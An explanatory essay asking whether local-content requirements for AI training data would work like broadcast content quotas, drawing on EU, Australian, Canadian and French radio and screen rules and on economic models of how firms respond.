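# Would local-content requirements for AI training data work like broadcast content quotas?

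## What a content quota does and what a training-data requirement would do

A content quota legally requires a broadcaster, cinema or streaming service to offer a minimum share of domestic or local-language work. The legal scholar Ivan Bernier, in *Local Content Requirements for Film, Radio, and Television*, traces quotas to the end of the First World War, when several European countries reserved screen time for their own films in response to a sudden inflow of American ones. Radio quotas came later, apparently first in Australia, where a 1942 law set aside at least 2.5 percent of music time for Australian composers. The governments that drew up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 included an exception for cinema quotas, and many countries still have some kind of content quota.

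A training-data requirement would apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. Some or all of the text and other material an AI model learns from (its training corpus) would have to come from a given country or region, or be in a given language. Governments have about a century of experience with quotas but very little with training-data requirements, so predicting the effects of these requirements means reasoning partly by analogy. The analogy works only if the two kinds of rule are similar in the respects that matter.

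### What a quota counts

Bernier (2004) distinguishes a content requirement, which obliges firms to carry a given percentage of local or national-language work, from a content restriction, which forbids something. Mexico's rule that 10 percent of cinema screenings go to domestic films is a requirement, while China's ceiling of 20 foreign films a year is a restriction. Hervas-Drane and Noam (2017), in *Peer-to-peer file sharing and cultural trade protectionism*, list both, though some of their figures have aged. A requirement puts a floor under a fraction:

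*local share = local minutes, screen days or titles ÷ total minutes, screen days or titles*

How much European content a broadcast quota requires depends heavily on which hours count toward the total. The European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) requires member states to ensure, "where practicable", that broadcasters give most of their transmission time to European works, but it excludes news, sports events, games, advertising, teletext and teleshopping from that time. A channel that fills 10 of its 24 hours with news, sport and advertising therefore needs European works for just over 7 of the remaining 14 hours, or about 29 percent of the day.

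According to the Australian Government's *Australian screen content requirements for subscription video on demand services* (2025), commercial television networks in Australia must show 55 percent Australian content between 6 am and midnight on their main channels, or 9.9 hours a day. On their secondary channels, they must show 1,460 hours of Australian content a year, regardless of how much foreign content they show.

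These quotas apply to what a station or cinema shows, while a catalogue quota applies to the titles a service holds, whether or not anyone watches them. Since its amendment in 2018, the European directive has required streaming services to have at least 30 percent European works in their catalogues and to give those works some prominence. The European Commission's *Guidelines pursuant to Article 13(7) of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2020) recommend counting titles, with one film or one season of a series as one title. The choice of unit makes a large difference because series of more than 26 episodes account for about 10 percent of the television fiction titles that the EU produces but 67 percent of the hours. A service that had to count hours could therefore fill its share with a few long-running soaps.

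The Commission also gives a deeper reason for the change of unit. An hour of local drama pushes something else out of a full broadcast schedule, but a service can add a European film to its catalogue without removing an American one.

An investment obligation instead sets a share of spending. According to the Australian Government's summary, a new Australian law requires streaming services with more than one million Australian subscribers to put at least 10 percent of their program expenditure for Australia, or 7.5 percent of their revenue, into new local drama, children's, documentary, arts and educational programs. These programs must be new, whereas a service can meet a catalogue quota by buying old titles, which does little for people trying to make new programs.

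### Why governments want them

The usual economic argument starts with a film's costs, nearly all of which go into making the first copy. One more viewer adds hardly anything. A producer with a large home market can recover the costs there and then sell abroad at whatever price buyers in each country can afford. Bernier notes that people often call this dumping, although strictly speaking it isn't. A producer in a small country has to recover costs from far fewer people while competing with imports at those prices. The Australian Government likewise says that in its market of about 26.6 million people, streaming companies often find it easier and cheaper to rely on overseas programs or acquire old local ones than to commission new ones.

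Another argument is that local films and songs may benefit people who never buy a ticket, by strengthening a shared identity, attracting visitors, or giving citizens common references for public debate. The producer isn't paid for these benefits, which economists call externalities. If they are large, a free market will produce too little local work. Bernier concedes that they are hard to verify and that makers of many other products could make the same claim, but agrees with the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, who thought it irrational to ignore a benefit merely because it can't be quantified.

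Even on that view, a quota is an imprecise tool. Richardson (2004) points out in *Cultural quotas in broadcasting I* that content rules affect only supply. They can put a local song on the air, but they can't make anyone listen to it, and the supposed benefit comes from listening.

Jobs are another argument for quotas. The Australian Government cites an estimate that put the country's screen sector at about A$847 million and the equivalent of 7,650 full-time workers in 2014–15. But this is an argument for supporting the industry, and on its own it would justify a subsidy just as well as a quota.

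### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts text. Before training, its developers split the text it will learn from into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word, or a word in a language the developers focused on less, may take several.

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the parameters reflect regularities in the corpus, including grammar, spelling, facts, styles and habits of argument. The model can reproduce some passages that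 appeared often in the corpus, but for the most part it holds no copy of the corpus that anyone could inspect.

Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, selected set of data, often questions paired with good answers. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open model from Swiss universities, lists 4,184,087 fine-tuning examples. Of these, 46,170 (about 1.1 percent) are for Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's national languages, and 6,179 (about 0.15 percent) are for Swiss-German dialects. A country's language can therefore enter a model at more than one stage, so a law would have to specify which stage it covers.

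Developers also choose the data mixture, the proportions in which different sources and languages go into training. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) illustrates the range of choices with eleven versions of a 100-billion-token corpus, in which the English share rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. German has 6.6 billion tokens in the version without English, 3.4 billion when English makes up 50 percent, and under 0.7 billion when English makes up 90 percent. Bengali falls from 2 billion to 0.2 billion as the English share rises from 0 to 90 percent.

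Most pretraining text comes from the web, where small languages have far less text than large ones. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, Spanish of 6.0 percent and German of 5.9 percent. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, counts web pages instead, and estimates that about 20 percent are in English and 19 percent in Chinese. The figures for English differ widely, so a legislator who wanted to peg a requirement to a language's "natural" share of the web would have to choose between the two measures.

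Neither figure offers much comfort to a small language. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose free archive of web pages feeds many training corpora, itself regards English as overrepresented in its data and in December 2024 started a project to bring in more of other languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a tabulation of Common Crawl's statistics for one 2026 crawl, finds 122 languages that each have less than a thousandth of the pages. (Its total for speakers is rough.)

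Small languages have less text online partly because fewer people write in them. Their speakers also publish in larger languages. W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use Norway as server location* shows English on 21.2 percent of the sites hosted in Norway. Much of what small countries have printed over the centuries has also never been put online.

### The same fraction with tokens in it

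A training-data requirement would put a floor under a fraction of the same form:

*local share = local tokens ÷ all tokens*

Suppose a developer uses the half-English mixture above, in which 1.74 billion of the 100 billion tokens are Greek, and a law requires 3 percent Greek. The developer could add 1.26 billion new Greek tokens and remove the same number of other tokens. It could train on the same Greek text more than once, if the law counts repeats. Or it could keep the Greek text unchanged and cut other text until the corpus is only 58 billion tokens, which would satisfy the law but very probably make the model worse for everyone, including Greek speakers.

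Someone also has to count the content. A regulator can check a radio station by listening to it, but it would need the developer's records to check a training corpus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows that a developer can do the counting. For one phase of training, it lists the number of tokens from each dataset, which ranges from 8,100 to more than 39 billion. Most commercial developers publish far less.

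A content quota acts on what people are offered, while a training-data requirement acts on an input that no user sees. When a radio station plays a local song, listeners know that they are hearing a local song. A Greek newspaper article in a training corpus is one of millions of documents, and training on it changes a very large number of the model's parameters by tiny amounts. Its influence may appear in an answer about Greek politics, in an answer about something else, or nowhere that anyone could detect.

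A training-data requirement might have a weaker effect than a broadcast quota because there are more steps between the rule and the public at which the effect can fade. It might also have a stronger effect, because a listener who dislikes the local songs can change the station, but a user can't get a model to answer from only the foreign part of its training data. Only experiments with actual models can show which effect is larger.

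It is also unclear whether a training corpus is more like a broadcast schedule, where local drama displaces imported drama, or a catalogue, which can add local titles without removing others. Local text displaces other text if the developer has a fixed computing budget, because that limits the number of tokens it can train on. A developer that can pay for longer training can add the local text and keep the rest.

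The motives for a training-data requirement are similar to those for a broadcast quota. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing concern that models trained mostly on Western and English-language sources fail to account for local languages, cultures and legal principles. It cites Singapore's SEA-LION project, which aims in part to avoid a "West Coast American bias", and Taiwan's TAIDE, which is meant to reflect Taiwanese culture as a counterweight to Chinese models. Both are sovereign models, built in or for one place to avoid depending on foreign ones. Governments also hope to keep more of the industry's jobs and profits at home, much as they do with film. The argument about underselling applies less well to AI. Training a model is a large one-off cost, like making a film, but each answer also costs money to compute.

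Three kinds of measure are under discussion in 2026. Origin rules, versions of which exist in China and Russia, set where training data must come from. Licences and levies require developers to pay for the works they use or contribute to a fund for new ones. One view in the debates about licences and levies is that minimum-content rules do not fit AI at all. Public corpora are collections of text that a state digitises or assembles for developers to use if they choose.

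### Four questions for every case

The results of a local-content rule, for songs or for training tokens, depend largely on what counts as local, how the regulated firms respond, what happens to quality and variety, and who pays.

What counts as local is rarely obvious. The European Union looks mainly at who made a work and who controlled the production, so a film set in Texas can count as European. For text, a law could go by language, the author's nationality, the place of publication or the server's location, and the English-language sites hosted in Norway would pass only some of these tests. Labels can also mislead. In the fine-tuning data for *Apertus*, a "Regional" category makes up 22.5 percent of the examples, but nearly 94 percent of that category comes from one question-and-answer set, WikiQA. The rest of the category makes up about 1.4 percent of all the examples.

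Firms look for the cheapest way to comply. Bernier cites work by François Grin and Catherine Hennis-Pierre, who reported that European television stations often replaced foreign drama with sport, news and game shows, which are excluded from the total used to calculate the European share. This raised the local share without any new local drama. An AI developer could likewise raise the local share of its training data by removing foreign data instead of adding local data.

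Richardson mentions two ways a music quota could disappoint on quality and variety. It could draw in artists who were not good enough to make a living before, or stations could fill it with domestic artists who sound much like the ones they already play. A training-data requirement raises a further worry, because text that improves a language model's Greek may replace text that would have improved its chemistry.

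The cost of a content requirement can fall on people other than the firms it regulates. Australia's streaming law puts the cost on large services, which may pass it on to subscribers, and the same package gives the public broadcaster A$50 million of taxpayers' money over three years. The cost of a training-data requirement could likewise fall on developers, on taxpayers if the state has to digitise the missing text, on authors if developers take their work without paying, or on users if models become more expensive or weaker.

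## Canada's radio and television rules and the problem of defining local content

Most Canadians share a language with a neighbour about eight times as populous, so nobody can reliably pick out a Canadian song or drama by ear. The federal regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), has therefore had to define what makes a work Canadian in order to run a content quota. For more than fifty years, it has mostly done this by counting the Canadians who worked on each song or programme.

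### The four-part test for songs

Canada's radio quota began in 1971, when AM stations had to make 30 percent of their music Canadian. The CRTC raised the quota to 35 percent of popular music at the end of the 1990s, and it has stayed there. The CRTC's *Canadian Content for Radio and Television*, a 2006 fact sheet, lists a weekly quota of 35 percent, and a witness in the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 25 septembre 2025* (2025) cited the same figure.

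According to the CRTC's *The MAPL system*, a song generally counts as Canadian if it meets two of these four conditions:

- Music: a Canadian composed all of it.
- Artist: the main performer of the music or lyrics is Canadian.
- Performance: the song is a live performance recorded wholly in Canada, or performed there and broadcast live.
- Lyrics: a Canadian wrote all of them.

"Canadian" here includes permanent residents and anyone who ordinarily lived in Canada for the six months before contributing to the song.

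The songs on Bryan Adams's 1991 album *Waking Up the Neighbours* failed this test. Adams had written them with the producer Robert John "Mutt" Lange, who isn't Canadian, and had recorded partly in London. They met only the artist condition, because no Canadian had written all of the music or all of the lyrics and the recording wasn't wholly Canadian. They therefore counted as foreign on Canadian radio, even though Adams was one of the country's biggest stars. By contrast, a song about Tennessee with Canadian music and lyrics passes even if an American sings it in Nashville.

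The CRTC has since added a special case for songs recorded after 1 September 1991. If a Canadian co-writes a song with a foreigner and gets at least half the credit for both music and lyrics, the song need only meet the artist or performance condition to qualify. This covers equal partnerships, but a song still fails if its Canadian singer wrote it with two Americans, split the credit three ways and recorded it in Los Angeles.

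French-language stations have a second quota: 65 percent of their popular vocal music must be in French. This one goes by language alone, so a song from Paris counts toward it and an English song from Toronto doesn't. The two quotas add up to exactly 100 percent. In principle, a station could therefore satisfy both with 65 songs from France and 35 English songs from Ontario, and never play anyone from Quebec. (Both quotas also have weekday daytime minimums, which stop stations from saving the required songs for the night.)

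The CRTC has suggested dropping the performance condition from the song test, which would leave music, artist and lyrics. SOCAN Magazine, published by the songwriters' rights society, supports the idea because it would give more weight to songwriters and composers. Participants in the CRTC's *Industry Discussions on Canadian Content Definitions for the Audio Sector* asked for more flexibility for Canadians who work abroad. In February 2026, Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* still listed the definition of a Canadian song among the larger open issues.

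### Points for programs and films

For television and film, the CRTC awards points for Canadians in key creative positions, and a production has generally needed 6 points out of 10. This was hard on small productions, because a documentary with too few of the listed positions to reach 6 points needed Canadians in every one it had.

In November 2025 the CRTC (2025) announced a new definition, to be followed by regulations, that replaces the fixed number with a percentage:

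*score = (points for positions that Canadians fill + bonus points) ÷ points for all positions the production uses*

A production needs at least 60 percent of the available points to count as Canadian, with no rounding up. The CRTC gives the example of a live-action production with a director and a screenwriter, worth 2 points each, and two lead performers, a director of photography, a composer and a picture editor, worth 1 point each. The total is 9 points. If only the director, the screenwriter and the first lead are Canadian, the production scores 5 out of 9, or 55.6 percent, and fails. If the composer is also Canadian, it scores 6 out of 9, or 66.7 percent, and passes.

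The story doesn't affect that calculation, so the passing production could be set in ancient Rome, as long as it meets the other conditions. At least 75 percent of service costs must go to Canadians, and at least 75 percent of post-production costs must be for work done in Canada by Canadians or Canadian companies. Canadians must also hold at least 20 percent of the copyright, and foreign companies that share it take on extra commitments to employ Canadian talent.

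A drama set in Halifax and adapted from a Canadian novel can earn bonus points for its setting and source, but it can't qualify as Canadian content if its director and screenwriter are both American. Canadians must fill at least one of those two positions and at least one of the two lead roles.

The new definition also adds positions to the list, including the showrunner (the person in overall creative charge of a series), which counts for 2 points. Companies disagreed about whether having a Canadian showrunner was a good sign that a program was Canadian. Netflix pointed out that its Canadian productions *Wayward* and *North of North* had foreign showrunners, while Paramount had used a Canadian one on *Beauty and the Beast*, which wasn't a Canadian production. The CRTC made the position optional, so it doesn't penalize a series without a showrunner.

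Humans must fill all the positions that earn points. Producers may use AI as a tool, but they can't credit it as the screenwriter and collect 2 points. McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026) notes that the CRTC did not set detailed rules for AI.

### Why regulators count people instead of themes

The CRTC originally proposed leaving cultural elements out of the new definition, which seems odd if the purpose of a quota is to let Canadians hear Canadian stories. Several groups agreed that these elements were too subjective. The Quebec producers' association quoted an earlier report's remark that "there are many ways of being Canadian." The Indigenous Screen Office feared that a cultural test would restrict Indigenous storytellers.

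IATSE, a union of stage and screen workers, took the other side. It said that other countries use cultural criteria that are easy to verify, such as where the story takes place, where the characters come from and what language they speak. The CRTC found this persuasive and created a bonus point, but it needed strict requirements to make the criterion checkable. All the lead characters, up to five, must be identified as Canadian or as members of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and the synopsis must also identify them that way. The story must take place entirely in an identified part of Canada. Read literally, this means a film about a Winnipeg family loses the point if part of the story takes place in North Dakota.

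A rule based on who made a work is easier to apply than one based on its subject matter, because officials can check it against existing documents. Contracts show who directed, passports or residence permits show who counts as Canadian, and rights societies record who wrote what share of a song. Two officials with the same file should reach the same result without watching the film. A rule about subject matter requires someone to interpret the work, and the applicant can dispute that interpretation.

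The test is convenient, but it doesn't measure what the policy is meant to achieve. A Canadian screenwriter may well bring a Canadian perspective to a story about ancient Rome, as the CRTC believes, but the production would get the same 2 points if the writer didn't.

Verifying artists' identities can also take work. The Indigenous Music Office, whose representative spoke at the September 2025 hearing, wants a 5 percent requirement on top of the two radio quotas. To support this requirement, the office is developing an Indigenous version of the song test, but it must first build a process for verifying who is Indigenous.

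### How record companies respond to a quota

A radio quota applies to stations, but whether it produces more local music depends on the record companies that sign bands. Richardson and Wilkie (2013), in *Faddists, enthusiasts and Canadian divas*, built a mathematical model that links bands, record companies, stations and listeners. In the model, each listener is loyal to one genre. Listeners called enthusiasts buy records by new bands, while faddists buy only from established acts. Airtime makes both groups more likely to buy. Each genre has one record company, which pays to record new domestic bands without knowing which will succeed. Foreign acts are already successful when they enter the market.

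The company has little interest in the sales of new bands as such. If one new band sells more, the company's other new bands in that genre sell less. It signs new bands because some will become established and win part of the faddists' spending. When all established acts get equal airtime, the company's part of that market is

*company's share = its established acts ÷ (its established acts + domestic acts no longer under contract + foreign acts)*

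The company weighs this share against the cost of signing bands and ignores how much listeners enjoy having more bands to choose from. It therefore signs too few, so a quota could help.

Suppose a genre has ten established acts, eight of them foreign, and each act gets 10 percent of the airtime for established music. If a quota limits foreign acts to 70 percent, the two domestic acts get 15 percent each. They sell more, which gives the company a reason to sign more new bands. After a while some of these succeed, and the number of established domestic acts grows. In another genre, with two foreign acts and eight domestic ones, foreign music already takes only 20 percent of the airtime, so the same quota changes nothing.

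New domestic bands therefore crowd into the genres where imports are strongest. Richardson and Wilkie call this the "Canadian divas" effect, after singers such as Celine Dion and Shania Twain, who Richardson and Wilkie think can become hard to tell apart from American singers. The country gets more local acts, but on average they sound more like the imports.

In the model, a quota that only just forces stations to change what they play still makes listeners and companies better off overall. Enthusiasts gain from the extra new bands, and faddists gain back from domestic acts what they lose in foreign airtime. A stricter quota isn't guaranteed to have the same benefit. Richardson and Wilkie also tried a rule that stations must play more *new* music, which doesn't guarantee it either. This rule raises airtime for all new bands equally, so the record company earns no more and signs no extra bands,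 while listeners who preferred the old mix turn the radio off sooner.

The model is purely theoretical, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that each genre has only one record company. If several companies competed, each could sign bands to take sales from the others, so there might be no shortage of bands to correct. Even within the model, the ideal policy is a subsidy for the cost of signing new bands rather than a quota.

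The point about crowding probably applies to AI better than the one about welfare. If a training-data requirement created a market for local text, suppliers would gain most in the subjects that foreign text dominates. They might write local versions of programming tutorials and product reviews, or translate popular American pages, before they produced anything distinctive to the country.

### What the music charts show

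Ferreira and Waldfogel (2010), in *Pop Internationalism*, tested the fear behind these quotas, that American music would take over. They used pop charts since 1960 from 22 countries that make up almost the whole world market for recorded music. Countries trade more music when they are close together or share a language, so English-speaking Canada is about as exposed to American music as a market can be. But the American share of the trade was small relative to the size of the American economy, and listeners everywhere strongly preferred domestic music, a preference that grew sharply in the decade before the study.

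Ferreira and Waldfogel thought that radio quotas might explain part of this growth. It is hard to be more definite because governments don't impose quotas at random, and a country that cares enough about its music to impose one may also subsidise it, teach it and buy more of it. The growth does weaken the case for urgency, since local music was gaining ground while satellite television and the internet were making foreign music easier to get.

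Canada's export successes don't settle whether the quota helped its musicians. Many participants in the CRTC's industry discussions credited the song test with helping to promote Canadian talent, but people in the industry have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Dion, Twain and Avril Lavigne built their careers under the quota, as did the Canadian musicians who sold nothing abroad. The quota has covered the whole country since 1971, so there is no Canadian comparison group without it. One would also expect the crowding effect, and living next door to the world's largest music market, to produce stars who sell well in the United States.

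### The dispute over who pays

An airtime quota costs the government almost nothing. Canada instead asked streaming services for money, and taxpayers have ended up paying most of the cost.

The Online Streaming Act of 2023 put foreign streaming services under the CRTC's authority, and in 2024 the CRTC ordered large ones to pay 5 percent of their Canadian revenue into funds for Canadian production, local news and Indigenous work. Legree (2026), in *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act*, reports that Netflix, Amazon, Apple, Spotify and others challenged the order in court and won a stay. Several made the first payment anyway, but the funds then learned that no new money would arrive by the 31 August 2026 deadline.

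By that time the government had reversed its position. In May 2026 the CRTC tripled streamers' required contribution to 15 percent of revenue. About two weeks later the government told the CRTC to back down and promised C$600 million of public money instead. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers’ financial contributions* that the American ambassador and the studios' trade association had both called for a change. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was looking at what the policy would cost Canadians.

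The law professor Michael Geist has compared the public money with what the funds could have expected from streaming services under the 2024 order. Geist (2026), in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*, gives these amounts, in millions of Canadian dollars:

| Recipient | Expected from streaming services | Now from taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada Media Fund | about 56 | 213.4 |
| Indigenous Screen Office | about 14 | 51 |
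| FACTOR and Musicaction (music funds) | about 24 | 52.5 |

The recipients have benefited, but the money covers only one year, to March 2027, and Policy Options' *Weighing Ottawa’s $600-million alternative to the Netflix tax* (2026) points out that it makes the future of Canadian content depend on decisions in Ottawa. In November the culture minister, Marc Miller, said the CRTC would set "strict minimums" for what the services themselves invest in Canadian content, which would replace a levy with an investment obligation. According to CP24's *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026), the prime minister's office wouldn't say whether contributions were still possible.

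Under an investment obligation, a great deal of money would depend on the definition of Canadian content. The studios' own figures, cited in the same article, put spending at C$5.3 billion a year on making films and series in Canada and another C$1 billion on financing Canadian content. An American series shot in Vancouver employs many Canadians, but the points system determines whether its budget counts toward the obligation.

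Canada broke off trade talks with the United States in the summer of 2026 and said this was partly because of American demands about how visible Canadian work must be on streaming services. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the real issue was the payments. CP24's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026) reports that the CRTC is going ahead with visibility rules tailored to each service.

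### Quebec's law on finding French-language work

Quebec has gone further than the federal government on visibility. In December 2025 its legislature unanimously passed a law on the discoverability of French-language content, or how easily people come across it on a service. BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025) reports that the province can now set minimum amounts of French-language content for platforms such as Netflix and Spotify. The law also covers makers of smart televisions and connected devices.

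It is still unclear how strict Quebec's Bill 109 will be. Blakes' *Bill 109 passes Quebec to regulate French language content discoverability* notes that key details, including which platforms must register, depend on later regulations. The law passed without a date for coming into force, and Cassels' *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio* (2025) expected legal scrutiny.

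A language rule avoids having to check the nationality of the people who made a programme, but it has its own problem of definition, because Netflix can dub almost anything into French. *Québec introduces Bill 109 on discoverability of French-language content on digital platforms* summarises the bill as first introduced, which would have created a right of access to "original French-language cultural content". The word "original" seems meant to exclude dubbed American series, but it would still admit French-language productions from France.

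### From songs to billions of documents

Songs and programs are among the easiest cultural works to label by origin because they come with credits and contracts. Once a song is certified, the label holds for every later broadcast. Even so, the CRTC is setting up an industry working group on metadata so that services can measure how much Canadian work they offer and how much of it people watch, according to Fasken's *The CRTC releases three new policy decisions* (2026).

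Web pages often don't name their author, let alone give the author's nationality. Checking a billion documents at one minute each would take about 9,000 officials a full year, and for many pages they would find nothing in that time. The rule that humans must fill creative roles would be even harder to apply, because an anonymous page carries no proof that a person wrote it, whereas a film has to name its screenwriter.

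Developers would have to use software to guess where each document came from, and small error rates matter a lot when local text is rare. Suppose 2 percent of a corpus is Canadian, and a program correctly labels 95 percent of the Canadian documents but mislabels 3 percent of the others as Canadian. It will mark 4.84 percent of the corpus as Canadian, and only about two-fifths of those documents will be. The developer could report in good faith that it had met a 4 percent requirement, even though only 2 percent of the corpus was Canadian.

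Software identifies a document's language much more reliably than its author's nationality, so a legislature might use language as the test for local content. This would work fairly well for Icelandic, except that foreign pages translated into Icelandic would count as local. It would not distinguish Quebec's documents from France's, or English-speaking Canada's from those of other English-speaking countries.

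The other option is to label whole sources instead of individual documents. A regulator could certify a newspaper's archive, a publisher's list or a government website once, from records of who produced it, much as the CRTC certifies a film. This would be cheap and fairly accurate, but it would favour text from organisations that keep such records over forum posts, comments and personal pages, where people write more as they speak.

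## French radio's language quota and how stations responded

Since 1996, French private radio stations have had to play a minimum share of songs in French, and a monitoring company logs every song on the main stations. The regulator can tell a song's language by listening to it, without having to find out who wrote it as Canada's regulator does. France is therefore a good case for studying how firms respond to a content quota when there is little room to argue about what counts.

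### The rules

Parliament passed the quota in 1994. Provendier and Victory, two members of the National Assembly, recall in their report *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* (2019) that some stations were then playing as little as 5 percent French songs. The original rule required at least 40 percent of a station's songs during the main listening hours to be in French or a regional language of France, and half of those had to be new releases or come from new artists.

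The law had five aims: to protect the language, give local work more exposure, support French producers, promote new artists and increase variety. Language was the legal means of pursuing all five in the European context, but it is an imperfect stand-in for the last four. For example, French-language songs by the Belgian singer Angèle count toward the quota, while a French band's songs in English don't.

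A song counts as French if more than half of its sung text is in French or a regional language, and the calculation excludes instrumentals. Staff at the monitoring company listen to each song and enter its language by hand, according to *La radio en 2024* (2025), a study by the national music centre (CNM).

Lawmakers later added special rules for particular kinds of station. By 2019 there were four sets:

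| Type of station | Minimum share in French | Further condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 40% | At least half from new artists or new releases | RTL, Chérie FM |
| Musical heritage (since 2000) | 60% | New releases may make up at most 10% of all songs | Nostalgie |
| Young talent (since 2000) | 35% | New artists must make up at least 25% of all songs | NRJ, Skyrock, Fun Radio |
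| Music discovery (since 2016) | 15% | All from new artists or new releases | Radio Nova, Ouï FM |

Since 2016, stations under the 40 and 35 percent rules have been able to lower their quota by up to 5 points if they commit to variety, for example by playing each song fewer than 150 times a month in the main listening hours. Individual agreements set other quotas. CNM lists some stations at 45 or 50 percent in 2024, and three, including TSF Jazz, with no quota.

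Under rules from December 2021, the quota applies only from 6 am to 10:30 pm on weekdays, and starts at 6:30 am on Saturdays and 7 am on Sundays. The regulator calculates each station's share monthly but generally judges it on a three-month average.

Some of the quota's detailed rules exist because stations found ways around the simpler version. A few stations played sixty French songs in one burst early in the morning, so a play now counts only if it lasts two minutes or covers the whole song. Until 2021, the definition of a new artist covered anyone without two gold records, so an act that never had a hit could count as new for life, and two established stars could count as new again by recording together. Provendier and Victory suspect that this loophole explains some unexpected duets.

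### A few songs, played over and over

The 1994 law set no minimum number of different songs. In 2014 Jean-Marc Bordes reported to the culture ministry that most commercial stations were meeting most of their quota with about ten songs. Some met three-quarters of it that way, and stations repeated French songs more often than international ones.

Part of the reason is that only 16 percent of the dance tracks stations received in 2018 were in French, according to Provendier and Victory. Suppose a dance station plays every track it receives but has to make 35 percent of its plays French. For every 100 tracks, the 16 French ones share 35 percent of the plays and the other 84 share 65 percent, so the average French track gets nearly three times as many plays as the average other track.

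In *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity*, Perona (2010) offers another explanation, in which a quota also drives whole genres off the air. In this model, each listener likes only one genre, and some genres have more fans than others. Each genre has one domestic and one foreign song. Listeners tire of either song if they hear it too much, and they keep the radio on only if their genre gets enough airtime to make listening better than anything else they could be doing.

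A station that wants the largest possible audience gives each genre just enough airtime to keep its fans. It starts with the most popular genre and works down until the day is full:

*number of genres = total airtime ÷ airtime needed per genre*

In the model, a quota makes the station replace some foreign plays with domestic ones. The station was already using the mix that satisfied listeners in the least time, so it now has to add more than one domestic play for each foreign play it removes. Each genre therefore takes up more of the day, and the station drops the least popular genres, including their domestic songs. The same thing happens in a version of the model with two competing stations.

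In Perona's numerical example, listeners like domestic and foreign music equally. If a station has 100 plays to fill and each genre needs ten, five domestic and five foreign, the station can cover ten genres. If 80 percent of plays must be domestic, each genre needs about 8.9 domestic and 2.2 foreign plays, and the station can cover only nine genres. A 60 percent requirement would reduce the number of genres by only about 1 percent. The loss depends on how far the quota is from the mix listeners want, so a quota close to that mix may do very little harm.

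The model also leaves out much of what a quota is meant to achieve. It has only one domestic song per genre, so stations can add domestic airtime only by repeating songs, and record companies can't respond by making more songs, which they do in Richardson and Wilkie's model of Canadian radio.

As evidence, Perona cites a 2007 study by Heritiana Ranaivoson, who found that the average song rose from 3.3 plays a week in 1997 to 6.6 in 2005. French songs' share of airtime grew by less than that, so the number of different French songs must have fallen. This fits the model, but the figures start a year after the quota took effect, and a lot else could have changed in radio over those eight years. The figures also count songs, so they can't show whether stations dropped whole genres. The prediction about repetition has decent support, mainly from Bordes, but the one about genres remains untested.

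In 2016, Parliament targeted the repetition directly. Past a certain threshold, a station's most-played French songs no longer count toward its quota. The station can still play those songs as often as it likes, but it has to fill the rest of its quota with other French songs.

The cap partly achieved its aim. The regulator's 2019 study of four major stations, which Provendier and Victory summarise, found that they were playing 23 to 46 percent more French titles and that very heavy rotation of French songs had almost disappeared. But the cap doesn't apply to foreign songs, and foreign hits kept most of the heaviest exposure. Between 2015 and the first half of 2019, the number of French songs among the 100 most played rose from 33 to 46, while the number of French-language artists in the top ten fell from three to two.

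Commercial stations unanimously opposed the cap. They blamed it for falling audiences and for pushing them to replace music with talk at peak times. Provendier and Victory thought competition from streaming could explain these changes just as well.

### Why airtime isn't the same as audience

The quota measures how often stations play French songs, not how many people hear them. *Commercial Broadcasting and Local Content* (Richardson, 2006) models this difference with two stations that each choose a mix of local and foreign music. The numbers below come from an earlier version, *Cultural quotas in broadcasting II* (Richardson, 2004).

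Listeners' tastes are spread evenly from all-local to all-foreign music, and people can switch between the two stations to get closer to the mix they like. They also dislike advertising, which funds the stations. Without a quota, one station plays 95 percent local music and the other 5 percent. The stations keep their playlists this different because similar stations would have to compete for listeners by running fewer ads.

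Suppose a quota requires both stations to play at least 20 percent local music. The foreign-leaning station moves from 5 to 20 percent. The local station moves further from it, from 95 percent to the maximum of 100. Any further increase in the quota brings the stations closer together.

As the foreign-leaning station adds local songs, people with mixed tastes spend more time on it and less on the all-local station. With a quota of 62 percent, the all-local station has a little under a third of the listening. Local music makes up 81 percent of what the stations play but a little under 74 percent of what people hear. Both figures were 50 percent without the quota, so the quota raises local music's share of listening, but by less than it raises its share of airplay.

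Richardson also tries an alternative, a public station that carries no ads and plays only local music. Local music then makes up slightly more of what people hear than of what the three stations play, because the lack of ads attracts listeners to the public station.

### Saving French songs for quieter hours

In Richardson's model, listeners reduce the audience for local songs by changing the station. A station can also reduce it by playing those songs when fewer people are listening. Suppose a station with a 40 percent quota has 300,000 listeners at 8 am and 100,000 at 9 pm. If it plays 40 percent French songs at both times, the French songs reach the equivalent of 160,000 listeners. If it plays 30 percent in the morning and 50 percent in the evening, it still averages 40 percent, but the figure falls to 140,000.

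Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, looked for this behaviour in the logs of 34 major stations that together had more than 90 percent of the market. They matched 11.5 million plays between January 2013 and April 2016 with each station's estimated audience in every quarter-hour of the day. The audience figures are averaged separately over the weekdays and the weekend of each week.

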